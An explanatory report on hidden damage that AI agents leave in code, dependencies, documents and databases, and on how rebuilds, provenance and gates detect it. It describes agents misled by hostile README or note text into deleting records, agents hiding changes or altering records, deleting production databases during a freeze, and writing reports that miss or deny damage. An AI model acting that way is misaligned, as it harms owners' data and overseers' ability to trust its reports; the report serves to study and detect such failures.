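# Detecting hidden damage from AI agents before it spreads downstream

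## How an agent's change travels, and why damage can stay hidden

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or calling tools. Software teams use agents to fix bugs, update the outside code their projects rely on, edit documents and change database records. The agent stops when the task ends, but the files, dependency lists, build caches, published packages and database records it changed remain. These make up the state the agent leaves behind. Anything that later relies on that state, such as a build, a user, another program or another agent, is downstream of the change.

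Latent corruption is a wrong change to state that causes no visible failure at the time. It can surface weeks later, in somebody else's software or in a decision based on a false record. Engineers have four main ways to check for it: rebuilding software from source, signing records of where it came from, comparing finished files, and inspecting changes before they take effect. Most of these methods come from software supply-chain security, which developed in response to attackers. Agents also introduce accidental errors, often too fast for a person to review their changes.

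### From an edit to a stranger's computer

An agent's change is easiest to follow through a small project, such as notes-api, the JavaScript example in *The package-lock.json guide*. It depends on Fastify, a framework for building web servers. Suppose the owners of notes-api also publish it so that strangers can install it.

The source is the text that people and agents edit. It usually sits in a repository, which stores every saved change as a commit. One source file, the manifest, lists the packages the project depends on. It is package.json in a JavaScript project and pyproject.toml in a Python project. The manifest of notes-api specifies Fastify "^5.6.0", which means 5.6.0 or any later release with the same major version, so a future install might use 5.7.0 or 5.8.1. Fastify's own dependencies also have version ranges, so the manifest allows a great many combinations of code.

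The lockfile, package-lock.json, fixes one of them. npm, the standard package tool for JavaScript, generates this file and records in it the exact version of every package, the address it came from and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package's bytes. Later installs then produce the same tree of packages even if newer releases have appeared, according to npm's *package-lock.json*, the official description of the format. The lockfile guarantees only that the versions stay the same, so if an agent locks a bad one, everyone who works on notes-api gets it. Version 12 of npm also ignores a lockfile that arrives inside a dependency, so someone outside the project who installs notes-api gets whatever the version ranges allow that day, unless the owners have bundled the dependencies into the package.

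A build turns the source into an artifact, the finished file that users install. For notes-api this may just mean packing the files into an archive. Other projects compile, bundle or compress their code until it looks nothing like the source. Builds often run on a hosted service, which may save time by keeping a build cache, a store of intermediate results that later builds can reuse. SLSA, a public standard for grading how far users can trust build and source records, describes the cache as a map from intermediate results to the inputs that produced them. A build that finds a matching entry uses it instead of redoing the work, so the new artifact can depend on what an earlier build stored.

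The owners then publish the artifact to a registry, a public store of packages such as the npm registry for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, which ties the file to a package name and version. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* that maintainers on npm and PyPI build their artifacts on their own machines or on outside services and then upload them, so the registry has no authoritative record of how the artifacts were built.

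Installation is the last step. When a stranger runs the install command, npm downloads notes-api, Fastify and everything Fastify needs. For years npm also ran any install script that came with a package, without asking. Version 12 turned this off by default in July 2026 (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026), and a project now has to approve the packages whose scripts may run. But code inside a package still runs as soon as a program loads it. The list of approved scripts is kept in package.json (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026), so an agent with permission to edit that file can also edit the approvals.

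An agent can send something harmful down this path while doing a small task. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) describes an agent fixing a failing build in a temporary sandbox. The agent generates a new lockfile, and npm picks fresh releases from the version ranges in the manifest. One of those releases has a backdoor that the old lockfile had kept out. The build now succeeds, and if the agent commits the new lockfile, the backdoored version remains after the sandbox is gone.

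### Latent corruption and detection delay

The natural way to judge whether a change is wrong is to compare it with what the owners of the state intended. SLSA applies this standard to source code, where integrity means, among other things, that a revision represents its producer's intent. Latent corruption is hard to find in large part because intent rarely exists in a form that a program could compare a change with. At notes-api, for example, nobody has written down why Fastify should stay below some version, or which customer records must never change.

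Detection delay is the time between a wrong change and its discovery. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a task that had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information on a case. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026) on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). The delay was 81 days for the police and shorter for Anthropic, which had to find the tip before it could report it. The entry seems to have done no damage downstream, because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached an investigator.

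Any list of known delays leaves out the corruption that nobody has found yet, so such figures probably look better than the truth.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) begins with three serious failures that were easy to see. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted an application's production database during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026, a coding agent at DataTalks.Club destroyed a production database and its automated snapshots, and in April an agent at PocketOS deleted the storage volume that held both the database and its backups. An application stops working when its database is gone, so its owners know to start a recovery, and in all three cases the data was recovered from a layer that the agent could not reach. If the database is still there but has wrong totals in two hundred of its rows, nothing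 similar alerts the owners. The nightly backup copies the wrong totals, and in time the last good backup expires.

An ordinary bug that the project's tests catch is not latent either. If an agent breaks the function that saves a note, and notes-api has a test that saves a note and reads it back, the test fails before the change spreads. Without that test, the same bug would be latent corruption, so whether a bug is latent depends on the project's tests as well as on the bug itself.

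### Why passing tests says little

Tests cover only the cases someone thought to check. In 2025, Columbia DAPLab, a research group, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools and catalogued what went wrong. It gives the example of a shop that takes 10% off the whole cart when an order exceeds $40. An agent might instead take 10% off each item that costs more than $40. A test with one $50 item would pass, because both rules give $45. But two $30 items should cost $54, and the agent's version charges $60. If no test covers a case like this, the program runs, the tests pass, and customers overpay until someone checks the total by hand.

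The group also found that the tools prioritised getting code to run over getting it right, and repeatedly suppressed errors. In a journal application, the request for an AI summary failed, but the code only logged the error to a developer console, and the user kept seeing "Generating…". A test that checks only for crashes would miss this failure. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and this tendency may be weaker in them, but a test suite cannot show whether it is.

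Tests are especially likely to miss flaws in dependencies. A flawed release of the web framework Fastify may handle every request in the test suite correctly and fail only on one crafted by an attacker. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard benchmarks for coding agents share this weakness, because they score whether the tests pass and treat the choice of packages as incidental. In the public projects they examined, 2.46% of the versions agents chose when adding or updating a dependency already had a known vulnerability.

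An agent usually runs tests in its own environment, against the packages it has just installed and the test data it has just created. These tests exercise the source files in its working directory, but not the archive that will later go to the registry, the build service's cache, or the newer version of Fastify that a user's computer will download next month. No test, however good, can detect damage that enters after it has finished running.

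Monitoring can fail in much the same way. *When Errors Become Narratives*, a 2026 taxonomy of silent failures in one working agent system, describes a scheduled job that was missing without anyone noticing. The helper that installed such jobs did not check the code that signals whether an installation worked, and it compared two counts with "less than" where it needed "equal to", so it showed a green check for an installation that the operating system had rejected. A scan of the logs could not detect the failure because a job that never runs writes no log. The paper traces the concealment to three separate small bugs of this sort.

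The agent's own report is weak evidence. In experiments with small open-weight models, Kaya and colleagues found that agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which they did damage, mostly because they ran out of turns first. At least 4% of the reports they did write missed the change or denied it. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) claims that in every case it covers, the failing component reported itself as working, and only wrong output further on or an outside audit exposed the fault. Some of this follows from the definition, since a component that reports its own failure is not failing silently. One wrong version number in a manifest is enough to cause a silent failure, so the paper's further claim that such failures always build up from many small deviations cannot be true in general.

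### Three causes, one kind of trace

Behind a wrong change there may be an honest error, hostile text that misled the agent, or deliberate tampering.

An agent can make an honest error, such as misreading a pricing rule, confusing two records or inventing a package name. Hostile text can also mislead it, because an agent may treat what it reads as instructions. *Package security problems for AI agents* gives the example of a package whose README, or introductory page, contains hidden commands that redirect an agent looking only for documentation. Data can also contain hostile instructions. Kaya and colleagues planted an instruction in a customer-support note and asked agents to summarize the latest notes. Some of the agents deleted records, as the note requested.

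Deliberate tampering can come from a person with stolen access or from the agent itself. Anthropic describes case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, including an agent altering records and an agent hiding a code change. Anthropic calls it agentic misalignment when a model pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions.

The resulting change can look the same in all of these situations. Suppose a commit to notes-api moves Fastify to a release with a security hole. The agent may have guessed the version number, followed an instruction in a README, or introduced the hole on purpose. In each case the commit shows one altered line from the same account, perhaps with the same message. Causes can also combine, as when an agent regenerating a lockfile mistakenly pulls in a backdoor that someone planted deliberately. To find the cause, an investigator has to look outside the changed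 file, at the agent's transcript, the text it had read and the login records. The cause affects the repair, since a password needs replacing only if it was stolen. It matters less for detection, because a check that compares files can flag the bad line whatever its cause, though it can't show whether the change was deliberate.

### The build equation and four test cases

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, from the project that promotes independently repeatable builds, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the artifact bit by bit. In the form of an equation:

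artifact = build(source, dependencies, environment)

"Build" stands for the instructions, and "environment" for the compiler, the settings, the cache and anything else on the machine that affects the result. Reproducible Builds counts dependencies as part of the environment, but the equation lists them separately because agents change them so often. A bad file on a user's computer can come from a wrong input in the equation, a fault in the build, or the file being replaced after the build finishes. Three of the four test cases below follow from these possibilities, and the fourth falls outside the equation.

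Wrong source means that a committed manifest names a flawed version or a package that does not exist. The build then follows the manifest exactly. A non-existent package causes a visible failure if somebody tries to install it straight away, but the name can also lie unused until a stranger registers it. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found such a name, react-codeshift, which a language model had apparently blended from two real packages. It first appeared on 17 October 2025, in a batch of AI-written instruction files for agents. When Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, described registering the name himself on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories referred to it. One to four downloads a day followed. Eriksen attributes them to agents following the files, which is plausible, though download counts do not identify who is downloading.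 These were commands in instruction files, not manifest entries, but an invented name in a manifest would expose a project to the same risk.

In the wrong build case, the source is correct but the build service uses a poisoned cache, one where somebody has inserted false entries. The environment in the equation is wrong, and nothing in the repository shows it. This happened to TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, on 11 May 2026. Attackers poisoned the cache of its build service and injected malicious code into the release process, which published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attackers did not need to compromise TanStack's npm credentials directly.

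In a wrong release, the source and the build are correct, but an error enters at publication, so the published file differs from what the source, dependencies and environment would produce. *Et Tu, Agent?* (de la Garza, Aubakirova and Lackey, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on Axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week. In the spring of 2026, an attacker took over a maintainer's account and added one dependency to the published package's manifest without changing the library's source code. An agent could produce the same kind of mismatch by accident if it uploaded an archive left over from an earlier experiment.

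A wrong record is a false entry that an agent writes to a live database, such as the tip on the Philadelphia police website. Because no build produced the entry, there is no source to rebuild it from and no artifact to compare it with.

The four kinds of check compare different things. A rebuild compares the published artifact with one that an independent party builds from the same source. The test is either that the two are identical byte for byte or that they are equivalent, meaning they differ only in ways listed as harmless. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build system produced an artifact. Verifying it means comparing the statement and the artifact's hash with what the user expects for the package. Artifact comparison compares a new artifact with an earlier or expected version. A gate is a fixed rule that can block a proposed write before it takes effect.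 It compares the write with the current state and with the conditions a valid change must meet.

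## What agents have been measured to corrupt

Researchers have looked for latent corruption by agents mainly in documents, dependency lists and code that a project has already accepted. Their studies cover wrong source and, in part, wrong records. None counts wrong builds or wrong releases, so the studies don't show how often agents cause either.

### Documents that pass through many edits

The most direct measurement comes from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). It tests whether a language model can make a long series of edits to a document without damaging it. The documents are real files from 52 professional domains, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation.

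Scoring an edit normally requires a correct result to compare it with, and experts would need a long time to write one for every task. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with its inverse. A model that carries out both perfectly reproduces the original document, so its output can be scored against the original.

One example is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first instruction asks the model to split the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. The second asks it to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. Each instruction starts a new session, so the model doesn't have the original ledger when it merges the files. If it dropped a payment during the split, it can't restore that payment.

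The two edits make one round trip, and the main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(original document, document after k/2 round trips)

where sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, usually given as a percentage. Ordinary text comparison would be a poor measure of it, because a small change of wording can be harmless and a small change of number can be serious. The benchmark therefore has a separate program for each domain, which breaks the document into its parts and compares those. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg costs nothing, while changing it to 800 g lowers the score.

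Suppose a recipe comes back with two of its ten ingredients wrong and everything else intact. If the ingredient part of the score were the share of ingredients that are right, the total would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92. An 8% loss is therefore a drop in the weighted score, not the share of words lost.

The method cannot detect errors that the merge reverses. If the model puts a payment in the wrong category's file but copies it correctly, the merge returns it to its proper place and the score is still 1. Anyone who used the split files before the merge would have worked from a wrong record.

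Laban and colleagues ran 19 models on 310 sets of documents and tasks. Each set also contained related files that the model did not need, as a real work folder would. The table gives the results for seven of the models. A critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

| Model | RS@2 | RS@10 | RS@20 | Runs with a critical failure by 2 interactions | Runs with a critical failure by 20 interactions |
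|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 18.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 14.9% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 30.5% | 80.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 34.2% | 85.8% |

The three best models lost an average of about 25% of document content over 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Models did much better on Python code, where 17 of the 19 scored at least 98%, the benchmark's threshold for finishing without meaningful loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that threshold in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on structured, repetitive files than on prose, and they had more trouble with edits that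 reorganise a whole document than with local changes.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. The stronger models' errors are harder to find because a simple check, such as counting the entries in a ledger, reveals a missing payment but not a changed amount.

### Why two edits do not predict twenty

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two interactions, 91.5 and 91.1, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1. Both finished higher than they would have if every later round trip had preserved the same share as the first, which would have left GPT 5 at about 41 and Kimi at about 39. Gemini 3 Flash began more than six points behind Mistral Large 3 and finished slightly ahead of it.

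This happens because models usually return a nearly perfect document several times and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one round trip, rather than losing a little in every round. These critical failures account for about 80% of all the damage, and most runs have not had one after two interactions. GPT 5 had suffered fewer of them than Kimi at that stage but more by the end. The first round trip also tests only one of the five to ten pairs of edits available for each document, so it may miss the edit that a particular model cannot handle.

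Some weaknesses barely show in the first few interactions. Each additional 1,000 tokens of document length (a token is a word or part of one) lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after twenty. Removing the unneeded files raised its score by 0.4 points after two interactions and 6.3 after twenty. Its score kept falling in longer runs, though more slowly, and was below 60% after 100 interactions. A good result in a short trial of a document agent is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform over a month of use.

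It is less clear how far these numbers apply to working agents. In the main experiment the models had no tools and wrote out the edited files in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. With these tools the models scored six points lower on average, and they often wrote out whole files even when they could have run code. The researchers note that this was not an optimised agent system. An agent that replaces only the lines it needs to change leaves the rest of the file intact, so better tools might reduce the damage considerably.

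The round trips are artificial too, since few people ask for a ledger to be split and merged ten times in a row without opening it. The loss also seems to depend on the model having to transform the text. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), strong models that only had to pass information on faithfully kept at least 97.3% of it after six handovers, as measured by questions about the content.

The newest GPT model tested on DELEGATE-52 dates from March 2026, and nobody seems to have published scores for later models such as Claude Opus 5. Scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, so the 25% figure is probably too high for the best models now. It is still the best evidence that a model can do lasting damage to a document over a series of ordinary requests without anything crashing.

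### Vulnerable versions and new dependencies

Models may have kept Python files intact, but an agent working on a software project also chooses packages and versions. A bad choice of either falls under the wrong source case. Two studies look at these choices in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge.

Singla and colleagues examined the dependency changes in pull requests by agents and by people. Agents added or updated 37,574 dependencies, and 924 of the versions they chose (2.46%) had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request was opened. For people, the figure was 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). A patched version was available for 86.58% of the vulnerable versions chosen by agents and 83.31% of those chosen by people.

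The agents' bad choices were also harder to repair. In 36.8% of cases, the project could get the patch only by moving to a new major version of the package, which can break code that relies on the old one. The figure for people was 12.9%. But critical flaws made up 23.3% of the vulnerabilities that people introduced, compared with 12.0% for agents.

The comparison is rough because the two groups may have been doing different work. Human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, while agents' pull requests averaged fewer than two. Many of the human ones may have been planned upgrades, which would help explain why people fixed 1,316 more vulnerable dependencies than they introduced, while agents introduced 98 more than they fixed. The gap is smaller in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which accounts for differences between projects. Agents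 there introduced 1.10 times as many known dependency vulnerabilities as people did for the same number of changed lines in dependency files.

Twist and Zhang (2026) report much less worrying results in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. Of 26,760 pull requests by agents, only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency. When agents did add one, they specified a version 75% of the time. Twist and Zhang call this behaviour conservative.

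Both studies use the same 33,596 pull requests from the AIDev collection, made by five coding agents in popular repositories. Much of the difference between their results comes from what they count. Twist and Zhang count pull requests, each of which can add many packages. The 345 they count add 2,128 dependencies, about six each, partly because some set up whole new projects. Twist and Zhang also leave out updates and removals, which make up 55% of the agents' changes in the study by Singla and colleagues. They would therefore not count an agent moving notes-api from a safe version of Fastify to a flawed one, but Singla and colleagues would.

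The samples also differ. Twist and Zhang cover four languages, while Singla and colleagues cover seven package ecosystems. But this does not fully explain why Singla and colleagues found about 24,000 additions by agents, more than ten times the 2,128 that Twist and Zhang found. If it did, most of those additions would have to come from the fewer than 7,000 pull requests in languages that Twist and Zhang left out. It seems more likely that the two teams' programs for reading manifests count different things as additions.

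Only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript pull requests (0.1%), a category that includes JavaScript, added a dependency, although 38.1% imported an outside library. Most of those libraries were presumably installed already, but the rate is so low that the program may have missed some additions.

The shared data may also have a gap, because GitHub does not supply file lists for very large pull requests. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) audited a later release of AIDev in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* and found no usable file list for 18.66% of the merged pull requests from June and July 2025. Almost all of the pull requests without one came from Claude Code. If the earlier release has the same gap, both dependency studies miss some of the largest changes, where an agent is most likely to set up a project and choose many packages at once.

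The vulnerability rate and the 1.3% can both be correct. Agents may seldom add a new package to an existing project and still choose a vulnerable version in about one of every forty additions and updates. The vulnerability rate covers only flaws that were public at the time, so it leaves out versions whose flaws became public later and packages that did not exist.

### An invented package name

The invented package name react-codeshift spread even though no such package existed until Eriksen registered it. The name resembles those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, which rewrite JavaScript code automatically. Eriksen traced it to a single commit in October 2025, which added 47 "skills" to a public repository. A skill is a text file of instructions for an agent on how to do a certain kind of task. At least two of these files contained instructions to run react-codeshift with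 npx, a command that downloads and runs a package in one step.

Most of the spread was plain copying. About 100 copies of the repository kept the file in the same place, and one user added it to more than 30 of their own repositories. One person translated the file into Japanese, and another replaced npx with bunx, a similar command, but kept the invented name. None of the 237 repositories containing the name was a major project.

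For the 89 days between that first commit and the registration, anyone could have claimed the name and decided what the command would run. A tool that checks whether each package exists would have flagged react-codeshift during that time, but it would have passed the package after the registration, even if an attacker had registered it.

npm recorded about 74 downloads on the day of registration and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. So something fetched the file 12 times after the first day, though the counts do not show whether the package ran afterwards.

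Eriksen infers that agents made these later downloads because, he reports, mirrors and security scanners usually download a new package of this kind 60 to 100 times on the first day and then stop. But a slow scanner, or a person who copied the command from the same file, would have left the same trace. The 237 repositories are much firmer evidence, because they show that an invented name can spread widely before anyone checks it, whoever made the 12 downloads.

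### How long defects survive after merging

A merged defect can go unfixed for a long time, whoever wrote it. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark built from real bugs, gives a rough baseline. When its agents begin looking for a bug, the lines that need repair have gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the project's own fix arrived another 293 days later. The lines may not have been faulty all that time, since a change elsewhere can turn correct code into a bug. Coding agents only began opening pull requests in large numbers in 2025, so no study of their work can yet observe delays that long.

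*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how long agents' own defects last. It covers 302,579 commits from 6,299 public repositories. Each commit is explicitly marked as involving an AI coding tool, for example by a line naming Claude as co-author. Liu and colleagues checked the code before and after each commit, using programs that look for known defects without running the code. They attributed a defect to the commit if it appeared only in the later version and on a line the commit had changed. They then searched for the same defect in the newest version of the repository.

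Of the 464,900 issues that could be tracked, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. An issue's age made little difference. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, with 28.2% and 19.4% for the groups in between. If maintainers kept finding and removing these issues at a steady rate, the oldest group should have had far fewer left. Many issues seem to disappear early while the rest stay, but the groups also come from different mixes of tools and projects, which could hide a decline.

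About 89% of the issues were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Only 6.0% were correctness errors and 4.7% were security problems, so the 22.7% is not the share of serious bugs that nobody has noticed. The other 77% were not all detected either, because an issue can also disappear when somebody rewrites the file for another reason. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were real and that the survival label was right in about 85% of cases.

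These programs also miss some kinds of damage because they detect suspicious patterns in code, and the code for the shop that takes 10% off the wrong items contains none. The most common issue was code that catches every kind of error, often without reporting it, which is consistent with what Columbia DAPLab saw in its test applications.

In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin wrote a function that used a variable called `cache` without defining it. The program worked until somebody called that function, then crashed. The maintainer fixed the flaw after 42 days. In December 2024, Devin left out the time limit on a web request in another project, so the program could wait forever if the server didn't answer. That flaw was still in the newest version Liu and colleagues examined.

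Another way to estimate delay is to see when fixes arrive. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days each, looking for later pull requests that fixed them. They checked some candidate pairs by hand and most with a language model, which was right about 90% of the time when it identified a fix. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests received a fix within the 30 days, and half of those fixes came in the first week. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's.

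The early fixes are encouraging, but the 30-day limit leaves out the defects that stay hidden longest. The study also ignores pairs of changes that share only lockfiles or other generated files, because almost every pull request touches those. If an agent locked a bad version of Fastify and someone corrected only the lockfile two weeks later, the study would not count the correction.

Xia and Miller tracked every line added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit changed or removed it, and classified that commit's purpose. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by humans. Fixes were most frequent in the first few weeks for both groups. A bug fix can change lines that were not faulty, so these are not defect rates, but the gap between agents and humans appeared early and lasted.

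In projects that merged more pull requests without review, agents' code tended to need more maintenance relative to human code, about 6% more for every ten-percentage-point increase in unreviewed merges. This association is modest and does not prove that review prevents the extra maintenance. Unreviewed merging is common even for sensitive changes. Soualhi and Suleiman studied agents' pull requests that change both an application and the files that build or deploy it. Depending on the dataset, between 43.1% and 56.2% were merged with no outside review, in a median of less than 31 minutes.

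Whether agents' code is worse than people's is still disputed. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from each group in Python projects and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less so. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) took files in which people had fixed bugs and looked at the last commit before each fix. That commit came from an AI less often than expected from AI's share of all commits. This is fairly weak evidence against agents' code being worse, because the last commit to touch a file may not be the one that introduced the bug.

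Some of the disagreement comes from method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. When they counted every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did after they accounted for one commit often changing many lines in the same repository. Code from agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's design on their own data and found that the result on bug fixes depended on how they classified a commit's purpose.

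These disputes concern how agents compare with people. For detection, it matters more that agents' defects get merged and that some remain for months, which the disputes don't call into question. Several of the studies use commits from 2025, so the rates may be lower for newer agents.

A test of newer models suggests that the problem persists. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of real pull requests in which the second fixed a defect introduced by the first. They gave agents the first task without mentioning the defect, then ran the tests from both pull requests. In one pair, a contributor to pytest, a testing tool for Python, changed how it recognises a Python environment, using a marker file that one common kind of environment lacked. The change passed review, and users reported the breakage 23 days later.

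Across eleven models, agents completed 60.7% of the original tasks, but only 14.8% without the later defect. About three-quarters of the solutions that passed the original tests failed at least one of the later ones. Agents did worse on defects that silently give a wrong answer (12.5%) than on defects that raise an error (18.5%). The original projects took a median of 88 days to repair these defects, measured between the two pull requests. This delay was not measured for the agents' code, but an agent that repeats the same mistake could well leave it in place for a similar time. Every change in the sample had already gone wrong once, so the results cannot show how often agents introduce defects in ordinary work.

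Five of the models fixed these defects 91.2% of the time when Patel and colleagues described the defects to them. Asking an agent to review its own work helped less. For Claude Opus 5, self-review raised the share of tasks completed without the later defect from 24.5% to 35.9%, but it lowered the share completed at all from 77.8% to 68.4% because some of the extra changes broke the original task.

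## Rebuilding from source to check an artifact

Rebuilding from source tests whether the file that users install came from that source. It can reveal a wrong build or a wrong release, which reviewers cannot detect by reading commits because the damage enters after the commit.

Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, write the principle as a formula:

src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) = build₂(src₂)

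Building the same source twice should produce identical artifacts. If they differ, the cause may be any input to the build, randomness in the process, or a later change to the file, and the mismatch does not show which. In *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) point out that a verifier cannot tell a harmless timestamp from a malicious change by the mismatch alone. They conclude that trusting software that does not reproduce is unjustified. Applied strictly, this conclusion would rule out most of the Python packages that Dietrich and White rebuilt.

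### The steps of a rebuild

Suppose the owners of notes-api publish version 1.4.0 on npm, and someone outside the project wants to check it. Solarin and colleagues wrote a program for this, the Artifact Verification Pipeline (AVP), which uses only what the registry and the linked repository make public.

Someone other than the owners who wants to rebuild a package first has to find the commit that the owners built from. Some packages come with this information, either inside the file or in a signed provenance record. Otherwise, AVP looks for a tag in the repository that matches the version number, then for a commit that mentions the version and was made between seven days before the upload and two days after it. If it finds neither, it uses the last commit on the main branch before the upload.

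Tags do not always identify the right commit. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of 2,984 popular PyPI packages in which tag-based methods failed for 15%. The wrong commit may also build without error. One tool that Dietrich and White tested was supposed to rebuild version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing library, but it used a commit from just before the project updated its version number and produced version 1.5.1. The tool's developers have since fixed this fault.

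The next step is to reconstruct the environment. For notes-api, the manifest and lockfile specify the package manager and dependencies, while a Python project specifies its build tool in pyproject.toml. AVP also copies the publisher's timestamp where it can, so the new files have the same date as the old ones.

AVP then runs the standard build commands for each registry, such as npm pack for npm. It doesn't rerun the project's own release process, because an attacker who had tampered with that process could also tamper with the check. The drawback is that a package with unusual build steps will probably not match.

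Finally, the stranger runs the build and compares hashes. If the hashes match, the two archives are identical. If not, the stranger unpacks both and compares the files inside.

### Reproducible and verifiable builds

A build can be reproducible even if no outsider can find out which source, environment and instructions the publisher used. Solarin and colleagues call an artifact verifiable if an independent party can start from the published file and recover enough of this information to produce an equivalent copy.

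When AVP built each package twice with the same settings, the two results were byte-identical for 93% to 100% of artifacts, depending on the registry. Far fewer rebuilds matched the published file. Most packages build consistently once the settings are fixed, but outsiders often cannot recover the publisher's settings.

Python projects on PyPI publish ready-to-install files called wheels and source archives called sdists. According to Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, neither format records which source the publisher used. A wheel can include a software bill of materials, which lists components and may also name the build tools, but an sdist has no place for one.

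Cannon proposes that build tools fill in these records automatically, so that publishers have no extra work. Trusted organisations that already rebuild packages could then report their successes to PyPI, and installers could prefer files that somebody had reproduced. Even without a rebuild, anyone could use the records to look up which packages had been made with a compromised build tool.

### Harmless differences and equivalence

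Most differences between two builds have mundane causes. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk on Debian's rebuilds, lists timestamps repeatedly before mentioning build paths and "all the rest". A program that writes the current time into its output produces different bytes each time it runs. Builds may also record the folder they ran in, add files to an archive in a different order, or compress them differently.

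A verifier can either remove these causes or ignore their effects. Solarin and colleagues define four levels of match, from strict to loose.

| Level | What has to match | Differences it allows |
|---|---|---|
| L1, byte-identical | Every byte of the artifact | None |
| L2, content-identical | The same files with the same contents | Timestamps, file order, compression, ownership and permissions in the archive |
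| L3, code-identical | Everything outside a fixed list of exceptions | Documentation, generated package metadata and similar content treated as non-executable |
| L4, behaviourally equivalent | What the program does | Any difference that analysis shows has no effect on execution |

They count L1 to L3 as verified. They did not attempt L4, because the analysis it needs may be unavailable, incomplete or wrong for a given package.

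L3 depends heavily on its list of exceptions. For PyPI, the list includes METADATA, where a wheel declares its dependencies, and _version.py, a generated file that contains Python code. If the comparison ignores all changes to these files, an attacker could add a malicious dependency to a wheel and still get an L3 match. Solarin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by treating an L3 match as evidence that an artifact corresponds to its source, but not as proof that every ignored difference is safe.

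### How many packages an outsider can verify

Solarin and colleagues ran AVP on 34,005 packages from four registries: npm, PyPI, Crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems (Ruby). They used the newest version of each package as of May 2026. The table covers the packages without provenance records, 4,500 from each registry. A rebuild counts as completed if AVP found a commit, built it and had something to compare.

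| Registry | Completed, as a share of packages sampled | Verified at L1–L3, as a share of completed rebuilds | Verified at L1–L3, as a share of packages sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
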